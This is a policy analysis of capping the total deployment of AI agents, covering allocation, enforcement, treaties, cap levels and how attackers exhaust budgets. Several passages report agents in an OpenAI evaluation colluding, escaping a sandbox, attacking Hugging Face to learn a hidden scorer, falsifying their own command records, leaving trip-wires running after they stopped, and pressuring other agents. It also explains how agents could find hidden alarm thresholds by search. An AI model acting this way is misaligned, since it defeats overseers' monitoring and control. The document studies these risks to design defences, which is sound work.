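A developer has similar advantages when it limits tokens. It controls access to its servers, can set a maximum length for each answer, and loses money if a customer doesn't pay. It has none of these advantages when a customer's agent buys parts or signs a contract. The customer's bank could check the agent's payments, but may not know which model the agent runs on.

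### Who is refused when the total runs out

If a cap is low enough to limit use, some customers will sometimes have to go without. Suppose a developer can provide 100 units of some resource, but a games studio, a bank, a hospital and a start-up want 160 between them. Their agents send requests in that order. In an auction, the bank would bid $9 a unit, the studio $4, the hospital $3 and the start-up $2.

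| Customer | Wants | First come, first served | Equal fixed shares | Auction | Hospital first, the rest shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 30 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| Bank | 50 | 40 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Games studio | 60 | 60 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Start-up | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Left unused | | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

First come, first served is the easiest rule to run, and the purchasing ledger uses it. But it favours whoever asks earliest, so customers would have a reason to reserve more than they need. Charging for unused reservations would discourage this. The rule also lets one faulty or hostile fleet use up nearly everything, as the colluding agents did in the purchasing simulation. Under a deployment-wide cap, such a fleet could shut out unrelated customers, including hospitals and banks.

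Fixed shares prevent this but can leave some of the total unused. In the example, the start-up doesn't need its last 5 units, while the hospital is 5 units short. A developer could lend out unused shares if it could get them back quickly. Equal shares also give customers the strongest reason to split accounts, because someone with 40 accounts would get 40 shares. Basing shares on past use would reduce that incentive but favour established customers over new ones.

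An auction gives customers little reason to split accounts, because they pay for each unit however many accounts they have. Using up the total just to shut others out also becomes expensive. But a hospital with a tight budget may lose to a games studio, even if most people would consider its work more important. An auction also gives the developer a conflict of interest, because it could earn more per unit by keeping the total scarce, or more overall by raising a cap meant as a safety limit.

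Developers already sell a form of priority access. OpenAI offers reserved capacity to large customers that want more predictable service, while other customers may find the model overloaded at busy times. This makes commercial sense when servers are scarce. If a safety cap caused the shortage, the same arrangement would let customers who pay more use more of the risk still allowed under the cap.

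Priority for essential services would give the hospital what it needs. Electricity companies similarly exempt hospitals from planned power cuts. But deciding what is essential is difficult. A hospital's agents might be monitoring patients or writing its newsletter, and the developer may not be able to tell which. Every customer would have a reason to claim priority, so someone would have to check the claims. Essential services would also need a limit, because a hospital's agents can go wrong too.

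Whichever rule the developer uses, stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause harm. For example, the agent might have cancelled an old order for medicine but not yet placed the new one. The developer could reduce this risk by refusing new tasks first and reserving some of the budget for tasks already started. Customers would then have to tell the developer where each task begins and ends, and some might describe everything they do as one long task.

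A combination of rules would probably work better than any single one. The developer could guarantee every verified customer a small share, reserve a limited amount for essential services, and auction the rest. With 100 units, it might give each of the four customers 10, reserve 20 for the hospital, and auction 40. The hospital would get its 30 units and the start-up 10. The bank would win all 40 auctioned units, for a total of 50, and the games studio would get only 10 of the 60 it wanted. The studio could then take the rest of its work to another developer, which would have no record of the units the studio had already used.

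## Enforcing a cap across developers and open-weight models

Suppose developer A caps its model at 100 units and its customers want 160. The refused 60 units of work can go to other developers. If a share *s* of it does, AI use as a whole falls by only

(1 − s) × 60

With *s* at 90%, the cap takes 60 units away from developer A's model but only 6 from the total.

For routine work, *s* is probably high. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a leading model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. A company whose agents read invoices could switch without losing much, but one that needs the best model for difficult research might wait until it can use that model again.

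### When a cap on one model still helps

A cap on one model still helps protect against a hidden flaw in that model. Suppose all 160 units run on model M, and a flaw makes every copy fail together on one day in a thousand. With M capped at 100, the other 60 units move to model N, which has its own equally rare flaw.

| Arrangement | Days with any failure | Days on which all 160 units fail |
|---|---|---|
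| Everything on M | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Split, with independent flaws | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Split, with a correlation of 0.4 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The average number of failed units is the same in all three rows. The cap makes the worst outcome rarer but smaller failures more frequent, which is a good trade if society can absorb the loss of 60 or 100 units but not of 160. The correlation of 0.4 comes from the betting experiment with small models, so it is only a placeholder for the correlation between dangerous flaws.

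The benefit shrinks if N resembles M. For example, N might pick up some of M's faults if its developer distilled it from M's answers. Customers might also move to a less careful developer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown in development could similarly leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

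Capping one model does little to limit the total influence of AI, such as the share of all payments or software changes that agents make. If ten developers each keep to a cap of 100 units, together they can still provide 1,000, and an eleventh developer raises that to 1,100. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe could run on many different models, each well within its own cap.

### Why published weights escape the meter

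Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, without sending requests to the developer's servers. The developer therefore can't count the tokens, refuse a customer or switch the model off. It can write a usage limit into the licence, but it can't measure usage to tell when someone exceeds the limit.

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier and become broadly available.

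A lag of some months between closed models and comparable open-weight ones matters for a cap on the most dangerous abilities, because it gives defenders time to prepare. It matters much less for a cap on how much ordinary work agents do. A model that can run a fleet of purchasing agents will still be able to run one months later, when a comparable model may be free to download.

Running an open-weight model still takes hardware. Suppose a server with eight AI chips can run 100 agents at a time. A fleet of 1,000 agents then needs ten servers, or 80 chips. A medium-sized company could buy or rent these without the model's developer ever knowing. Anyone counting the agents would have to track the hardware, money or services they use.

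### Cloud companies, chips, payments and services

| Point of control | What it can see | What it could refuse | How a customer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long | Renting more chips | Use several clouds, a reseller or its own servers |
| Registry of chips and data centres | Who owns the chips and where they are | A sale, a transfer or a permit | Smuggle chips or leave small sites unreported |
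| Payment network | Payer, payee and amount | A payment | Pay as a human, or through another bank or a cryptocurrency |
| Service that agents act on | The requests that reach it | A request or an account | Imitate a human user or spread requests over many services |

None of the four can reliably tell which model an agent runs on. This makes it harder for them to enforce a cap on a single model, but is an advantage when the cap covers AI in general. If the games studio switches from developer A to developer B, its bank still sees the same studio's payments.

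**Cloud companies** are the most studied of the four. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, examines how they could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. It considers three technical tasks: verifying who a customer is, classifying what the customer's chips are doing, and accounting for the computation used. A cloud company already has much of the information it needs for the third task, because it bills by the hour. The 80 chips in the example would appear on a bill as 1,920 chip-hours a day.

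The cloud company would have to distinguish training a model from running one, because a cap on deployment covers only running. That would require inspecting customers' work closely, which conflicts with the confidentiality that many customers pay for. Even with perfect classification, the company could total only the agents' compute, not their external actions.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal was not designed to cap a model's total authority or resources, and neither requirement would cover an American company running 1,000 purchasing agents. Identity checks could still help enforce a deployment-wide cap, because a cloud company that knows who its customers are can add up what each one rents.

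The customer might be an AI agent rather than a person or a company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, on "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. An identity check would hinder such an agent, which would need stolen documents, a person willing to help, or a cloud company that doesn't check identities.

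**A registry of chips and data centres** would cover published weights run on private servers, which every other kind of compute record misses. It would give an upper limit on how many agents can run, whichever models they use. If a country has a million chips and each can support at most 12 agents, no more than 12 million agents can run there at once. But the registry can't show whether a chip is running agents, training a model or idle. The upper limit also rises whenever better software lets a chip support more agents, so a regulator would have to keep revising it.

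**Payment networks** are the best place to cap spending. A bank could set a hard limit on the total that an owner's agents spend from an account. But to limit one model's spending, the bank would need a trustworthy label on each payment identifying the model that ordered it. An owner could also split the spending across several banks, so that no single bank would see the total.

**The services that agents act on** can observe actions directly. An online shop can limit orders from agents, and a code-hosting site can limit changes. But each service protects only itself, so a fleet could make 10 requests to each of 100,000 sites, a million in total, without standing out at any of them. Tomašev and colleagues propose to address this by separating agents from the open internet and the real financial system. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and a human would verify actions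 such as payments before they took effect. A ledger at the gateways could add up the actions of every agent that used them, whichever model it ran on. However, few businesses would accept human checks on routine payments, and an agent on a private server could bypass the gateways unless the bank or shop it dealt with required them.

Combining these points would catch more than any of them alone. The bank could require an owner's account number from a registry with each payment an agent makes, and the cloud company could ask for the same number before it rents out chips. A customer evading the cap would then have to avoid both. Even if the customer keeps the 80 chips in their own basement, the purchases still have to go through a bank.

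### A model withdrawn by government order

The US government showed that it could reduce a model's permitted use to zero on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were restored on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order issued in June had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

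The withdrawal worked because Anthropic controls access to its models and could stop serving them to everyone. The government didn't need to count customers, agents or payments. This is the simplest possible cap on a model's deployment, but it can only allow all use or none, and shutting the models off interrupts every agent in the middle of a task.

The order also left Anthropic's older models and every rival's models in use, so customers could switch to those. A similar order against Kimi K3.1 Pro would have achieved much less, because Moonshot could take the weights off its own site but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

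### Limits on capability and limits on deployment

Most recent proposals for joint action by developers would limit how capable a model may become, or how quickly. They are easy to confuse with deployment-wide caps because several developers would share either kind of limit.

| | Limit on capability or training | Deployment-wide cap |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Test scores, prediction error or training compute | Compute, money and external actions of running copies |
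| What it still permits | Any number of copies of a permitted model | A more capable model within the same total |

A capability limit could increase deployment. If a developer cancels a training run on 50,000 chips, it can use those chips to run the models it already has. At 32 chips per copy of the weights, the chips could run about 1,560 more copies, each serving many agents at once.

The shared limits have many supporters, including five state legislators behind AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. On September 3, 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, with verification by independent third parties. They presented it as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could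 act. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party safety auditors, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

The statement gives no figure for the pace, no way to measure it and no penalty, and it covers only the development of models. A developer could comply with it fully while doubling the number of agents it runs each month.

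Nine days later, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They were responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Policymakers around the world had a mixed reaction, according to *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White).

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would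 check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the yardstick, following a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

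loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Under a perplexity limit, developers would not be allowed to train a model whose perplexity is below an agreed figure.

This is a far more exact standard than "adequate safeguards", but a developer could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on text containing a Z would be infinite, although it could do almost everything else. More subtly, a developer could make the model with a perplexity of 8 give a probability of one in a trillion to the correct token 1% of the time. This would raise its perplexity to about 10.3 without changing its ability on the other 99% of tokens.

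Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the developer had hidden. They admit that some cases would be hard to judge. A developer might have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or what it trains the model to predict, and either change would make the figures harder to compare.

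Perplexity also doesn't account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss after the first stage but capability scores of 127 and 149. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing model into a superhuman AI researcher.

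On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

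Larsen and colleagues also raise a difficulty they call overhang. While a limit holds, developers keep finding better training methods that they aren't allowed to use. If the limit is lifted, or one developer breaks it, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates, because the delay is valuable and the standard could improve over time.

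A cap on deployment also creates an overhang if developers keep buying chips while the cap holds down the number of running agents. That number could then multiply within hours of the cap's removal. Raising the cap in steps would prevent such a jump, much as Anthropic's ramp limit does for a single customer.

### How rivals could check one another

A developer that keeps to a shared cap loses business to one that doesn't, so each wants proof that the others comply. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a sandbox, and quotes OpenAI as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

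Proving compliance with a cap requires disclosure, which also has drawbacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer idea of how advanced the company is. The figures needed to check a deployment-wide cap would be at least as sensitive, because the number of tokens a developer serves roughly shows how much it sells.

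An independent auditor could collect these figures and publish only whether each developer had stayed within its cap. The auditor would need to check the figures against something else, such as how many tokens the developer's chips can produce. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to produce 3,000 tokens a second, and reports 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could have produced about 26 trillion. The 16 trillion difference might come from idle time, training, or agents that the developer left out of its report.

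Bills to customers would help only with the agents that customers pay for. No customer's bill would have included the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them itself. Random inspection would work better. If 10% of the chips are running unreported agents, an auditor who inspects 30 chips at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

This works only if the developer can't learn which chips the auditor will inspect, and if the auditor can tell what a chip is running. It also requires a full list of the developer's chips, including those it rents. An auditor could draw up that list with a registry of chips and the cooperation of cloud companies. Without them, a developer could run the unreported agents in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

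### Competition law

Rival developers that agree on a cap might be breaking antitrust law, even if they are honest and have a good auditor. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a leading example, and a joint pause in developing and releasing models could count as such an agreement.

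A joint cap on deployment looks even more like a limit on output than a pause does, because developers would be agreeing on how much of an existing product to sell rather than on what not to build. Such an agreement would probably raise the product's price.

Felstead's comparison of three kinds of pause carries over to caps fairly well:

- **Each developer decides alone.** This raises little concern, because section 1 applies to agreements. Developer A may cap its own model for safety reasons, but then the refused work moves elsewhere.
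- **Developers sign an agreement with one another.** This carries the greatest risk. The terms that make it work, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, are also good evidence that an illegal agreement exists.
- **Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** This is easier to defend, but one developer's result can still restrict another's output.

The third arrangement suits separate caps better than a single industry total. If ten developers each have a fixed cap, one developer's use doesn't affect the others, but if they share 1,000 units, every unit that developer A uses is one that developer B can't sell.

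Courts may not accept safety as a defence. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding on the grounds that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mainly harm outsiders. But a developer that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

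The risk is already real. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported an antitrust suit on September 21, nine days after the developers' endorsements. The suit alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paid subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360 reported the Trump administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law gives the companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

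Clearer guidance would help in marginal cases, but it can't authorise an agreement that the statute forbids. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry on whether to issue new ones. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) responds to that inquiry.

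Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. The same reasoning favours a cap set by a regulator. The SEC's market access rule already requires each broker to have limits, so brokers don't need to agree with one another to adopt them. Congress could require every developer above a certain size to cap and meter its model, and give a regulator the power to add up the totals. Felstead sees no sign that a law on pauses is imminent, and a law on deployment totals has even fewer advocates.

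### Treaties that count computing clusters

National law also applies only within a country's borders, and the leading open-weight models come from China. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki want an international body able to slow frontier development if necessary. Others have proposed treaties that limit computing power directly. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard limits on the computation used to run neural networks as well as to train them.

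A limit on the computation used to run AI systems comes closer to a deployment-wide cap than most of the later proposals, but to bound the total, a treaty would have to limit each country's or each developer's computation as a whole. A limit on each system separately is a per-agent limit on a larger scale, and anyone can exceed the intended total by running more systems.

Hardware is easier to count than computation because inspectors can see hardware. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city. Inspectors could compare its power use, cooling equipment and chip purchases with what its owner declared.

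Treaties based on training compute are harder to enforce, and their thresholds quickly become outdated. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used. A treaty that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered those models, and inspectors who relied on public estimates might not have realized this.

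Counting clusters avoids that problem if the threshold is low enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without international monitoring. That limit would cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together.

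It would not cover a fleet of agents nearly as well. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example need ten servers with eight chips each. Their owner could put each server in a different building, which would keep every building under the threshold. Each server would draw about 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Splitting up a training run this way is difficult because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas agents in different buildings can work together by sending one another short messages.

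A treaty could forbid the split by counting all the chips that one owner controls, wherever they are. Inspectors would then need to know who owns each server, and someone hiding a fleet could divide its ownership among ten companies. The treaty would still make it hard to hide a very large fleet, because a million agents would need 10,000 such servers, and somebody would have to buy 80,000 chips from the few companies that make them.

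## How high to set a cap, who sets it, and what it leaves uncounted

A cap's level can come from working backwards from a harm. Whoever sets the cap names a harm that it should make impossible, estimates the least money, compute or number of actions the harm requires, and sets the total below that with a margin. If the least amount is M and the margin is k, the cap is

C = M / k

### A harm that needs a lot of money

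Suppose the harm is a group of agents using their customers' money to run a million agents of their own on unsupervised hardware for a month. This takes 80,000 chips, by the previous section's figures. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost $2.4 billion, while renting them for 30 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $173 million. The cap has to stop the cheapest route, so M is $173 million, and dividing it by a margin of four gives a cap of about $43 million a month.

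The margin covers errors in the estimate. If the rental price fell to $1 an hour, M would drop to $58 million and the cap would still be low enough. If better software then let each chip run twice as many agents, M would drop to $29 million and the cap would be too high. Someone would have to revise the estimate regularly, and outsiders may not know when it has gone out of date. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that the low training compute of Anthropic's recent models creates a similar problem for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. A reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have taken more compute to train.

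A monthly cap also resets, so the agents could pay a cloud company $43 million in advance each month and have paid the whole sum after four months. The cap therefore delays this harm by M/C months, and prevents it only if someone stops the agents in that time.

### A harm that needs one message

An agent could email a hospital's master password to a criminal using one message and less than a cent's worth of tokens. Because one message is enough to cause this harm, a cap on messages would have to be zero to prevent it, whatever the safety margin.

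Any cap low enough to prevent this harm would also stop agents from sending email. The hospital has to rely on permissions instead, for example by ensuring that no agent can both read the password and write to outsiders. The same goes for any harm that takes only a few ordinary actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a trade secret.

### When ordinary work needs more than the harm does

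Even an expensive harm can require less money than people ordinarily spend through a popular model. Suppose 10 million people each let agents running on one model spend $20 a month on shopping. Their legitimate total, L, is $200 million a month, more than the $173 million the harm requires. A cap of $43 million would block nearly 80% of the shopping.

A cap above L leaves room for the harm. But budgets need some slack, and Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. With a 15% reserve, the cap would be about $235 million, and $35 million of it would normally go unspent. The misaligned agents could collect $173 million from that slack in five months without displacing any purchases.

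A single overall cap works only if doing serious harm takes far more agents or resources than legitimate work does. That was far from true in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's evaluation had 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 2.3% of them, so a cap low enough to rule out a group of that size would have stopped almost the entire evaluation.

### Narrower caps

A narrower cap can help if it covers something that the harm needs and ordinary work mostly doesn't.

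| Cap | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One overall total | The harm needs more than all ordinary work combined | A small group hides inside a large total |
| By type of action | The harm needs actions that are otherwise rare | Someone mislabels the actions |
| By coordinated group | Someone can identify the members | The members hide their links or have none |
| On the rate of growth | The harm needs a sudden increase | The group grows slowly, or existing agents change their purpose |

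A cap can also apply to a single type of action. If the shopping agents spend only $5 million a month on computing power, a separate cap of $43 million on those payments would leave ordinary customers plenty of room. M is then about 35 times L, where before it was smaller. But the cap works only if payments are labeled correctly, and an agent could disguise the rental of computing power as consulting fees.

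*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) applies the same idea to developers. In its example, research that makes models more capable takes 66% of a developer's compute without a limit and 20% with one. Outside auditors would check how the developer classifies its work. Dean and Larsen expect that companies under pressure would misclassify research or move it to outside computers, and think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. For a developer with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips, enough for 75,000 agents at the previous section's rate. The proposal would also increase deployment, raising the share of compute that serves customers from about a fifth to about half.

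A limit of $1 million a month on any group of cooperating agents would stop the rental scheme without affecting separate shoppers. But the group could pose as 173 smaller ones, and the limit would miss agents that respond to the same trigger without communicating, because they are not a group. An honest team, such as the 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, would also need an exemption.

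A cap can also apply to the rate of growth. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a staged response to triggers such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or in the number of new tools that agents create. The stages would range from higher transaction fees or rate limits for the fastest agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. A limit on growth would slow a runaway fleet, but a limit of 10% a month would still let a total triple within a year. It can also miss a change of purpose. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents switched from other projects within hours, and because they were already running, the switch itself didn't increase the number of agents.

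Caps by type look the most useful of the four, at least for rare and expensive actions that a bank or supplier can recognise without the agent's help.

### What no meter records

All of these caps miss influence that doesn't pass through a metered action.

Persuasion is the clearest example of what a cap leaves uncounted. An honest answer about an election and a slanted one may use the same number of tokens, so a ledger would count them the same. A developer could cap the number of political conversations, but that would reduce honest answers as well as slanted ones.

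A cap on agents' payments doesn't count what people spend on a model's advice. If 10 million people ask a model what to buy and 1% of them each spend $50 on its recommendation, they spend $5 million, none of which is recorded as an agent's payment. A strict cap could increase this uncounted spending, because a company whose agents had run out of budget might have them recommend purchases for employees to approve with a click.

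Programs can keep running after the agent that wrote them has stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the OpenAI evaluation had set up automated "trip-wires" that activated when an agent submitted its task and sent information to the message board after that agent had stopped. A registry would have listed the agent as finished. A ledger could charge a program's payments to the owner of the agent that wrote it, but only if the program still had to go through the checkpoint.

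Knowledge passed between agents is also hard to count against a cap. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board, where hundreds of others could use them. Agents also shared a technique for falsifying records of their own commands. It took several rounds to develop, and some early testers lost their runs in the process, but later agents could copy it.

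Resetting a budget each morning doesn't erase what the agents learned the day before, which also affects how high the cap should be. An estimate of M based on the first attempt includes the resources used in every failed experiment, but a second attempt may need only the finished method.

### Slowing agents down until people notice

A defender of caps can reply that a cap doesn't have to make a harm impossible. It only has to slow the agents down until people notice and step in. In symbols, the cap succeeds if

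time to cause the harm > time to notice + time to respond

The reply is convincing for the rental scheme. Collecting $173 million from unused budget takes five months, and a company that checks its bank statements monthly should notice the missing money long before then.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder test. An agent found a way to exploit Hugging Face's servers in the early morning of July 11, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after the first exploit. If a cap had slowed the agents tenfold, getting from the exploit to running code would have taken about four days instead of roughly ten hours, so a response after two days would have come before any agent ran its code on the servers.

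But slower agents may also take longer to detect. If the defenders reacted after seeing a certain number of strange requests, a tenfold slowdown would have delayed the alarm tenfold too, and the cap would have gained them nothing. The extra time helps most when people check on a schedule, as with a monthly audit, because the timing of their checks doesn't depend on how active the agents are.

People also have to act on what they see. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Either nobody noticed the boards, or someone did and no lasting fix followed. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If later agents hide better, people will take longer to notice what they are doing,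 and a cap that once gave them enough time will no longer do so.

Slowing agents down helps against harms that build up over time, like the rental scheme, and makes regular inspection part of the cap. It does not prevent harms that take only one message.

### Known thresholds and hidden triggers

Agents that know a threshold can stay just under it. If an alarm goes off at 1,000 payments a minute, a fleet that makes 999 a minute never triggers it, yet can make more than 1.4 million payments a day. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it, so Tomašev and colleagues want triggers to be hidden and changeable. They compare this to financial audits, where companies don't know exactly what the auditor will examine.

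Suppose the supervisor secretly picks a new threshold each day, anywhere from 600 to 1,000. A fleet at 999 payments a minute will now set off the alarm almost every day. At 700, it has a 25% chance each day, and a 94% chance of setting off the alarm at least once in ten days:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Only a fleet that stays below 600 payments a minute is sure to avoid the alarm. But an honest business making 800 payments a minute would set it off every other day, so a hidden trigger is better for starting an inspection than for blocking payments. Customers need to know the hard limit in advance so they can plan their work.

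Agents can also try to find out what the trigger is. If it never changed, they could locate a threshold among 400 values in about nine tries by testing the midpoint of the range, then the midpoint of whichever half remained, and so on. A fleet might lose one agent with each try, but the agents in the OpenAI evaluation were willing to accept that loss. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks.

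That evaluation also shows how secrecy can backfire, since the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn about the hidden scorer. A supervisor who hides a trigger has to assume that agents will look for it, and should keep it on a system they can't reach.

### Using up the budget to stop everyone else

An attacker can use a shared budget to stop other people's work without stealing anything. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler warn that an attacker who cannot steal much through their ledger could hoard reservations instead.

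In the purchasing example, a $50,000 order reserves $26,000 of the $250,000 budget. Nine such orders reserve $234,000, which leaves too little for a tenth. The attacker can cancel them all just before the payments go through, then reserve the money again. This costs the attacker nothing, and the ledger never exceeds its limit.

The expiring reservations and maximum shares described earlier would help, but an attacker can renew an expired reservation unless the runtime also limits renewals, and twenty colluding principals can still fill the budget if each is allowed 5% of it. Charging a small fee for cancelled reservations would make the attack cost money, but honest customers who change their plans would pay it too.

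An outsider can drain a budget without having an account at all. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attackers who control the answers from an outside service that an agent already uses, such as a document search. Many agents keep every answer in their context, and the customer pays for the model to process all of it again at each step. If the first request has P tokens and each answer adds T, the total input over N calls is

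N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

With P at 1,000 and 20 calls, 500-token answers produce 115,000 input tokens in total. If the attacker pads each answer to 10,000 tokens, the total is 1.92 million, about 17 times as much.

No ordinary session in the tests cost more than 2.5 cents, while the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40. Using up a budget of $1 million a day would take nearly 300,000 such attacked sessions. A single customer is unlikely to run that many, but a model with millions of users might reach that number if many of their agents relied on the same compromised service. Under a deployment-wide cap, customers who had never used the service would then lose access too.

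Zhang and colleagues stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed by limiting the size of each request, its growth, the number of repeated calls and the total spending. Compressing old answers also helped and preserved most of the agent's ability to finish tasks that depended on them, whereas deleting the answers made most of those tasks fail. In a random sample of 95 public code repositories for connecting agents to outside services, the researchers found that only 17 had a working safeguard of any kind and only one had a limit on cost.

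The wider a budget's coverage, the more an attacker gains by exhausting it, which strengthens the case for guaranteeing each customer a small share.

### Who can change the cap

Someone has to be able to raise or lower the cap and grant exemptions. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their supervised market needs some central enforcement, and warn that powerful people or the AI agents could take control of it. Whoever did so could disable the safeguards, bypass them or use them against others.

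Agents could realistically gain control of the ledger. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation obtained administrator access to the package repository they were using to communicate. Like that repository, a ledger would be a service shared by every agent, and administrator access to it would let them rewrite the budget.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why capture by people could be worse. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could do much of their work instead. Two of the main dangers the paper describes are that a few people get exclusive access to the most powerful systems and that AI systems are secretly loyal to them.

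A cap could create exclusive access of this kind. Suppose ten developers each have a cap of 100 units, and the head of the agency that sets the caps secretly exempts one developer. If that developer runs 1,000 units, it has more than the other nine combined. Without a cap, its rivals could have expanded to match it. An exemption is therefore more valuable when the cap limits everyone else more effectively.

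An example illustrates the case for dividing the power to raise a cap. Suppose the developer's safety team, an outside auditor and a regulator share that power. Each has a 5% chance of being under improper control when someone requests an increase and, separately, a 5% chance of being unable to respond in an emergency.

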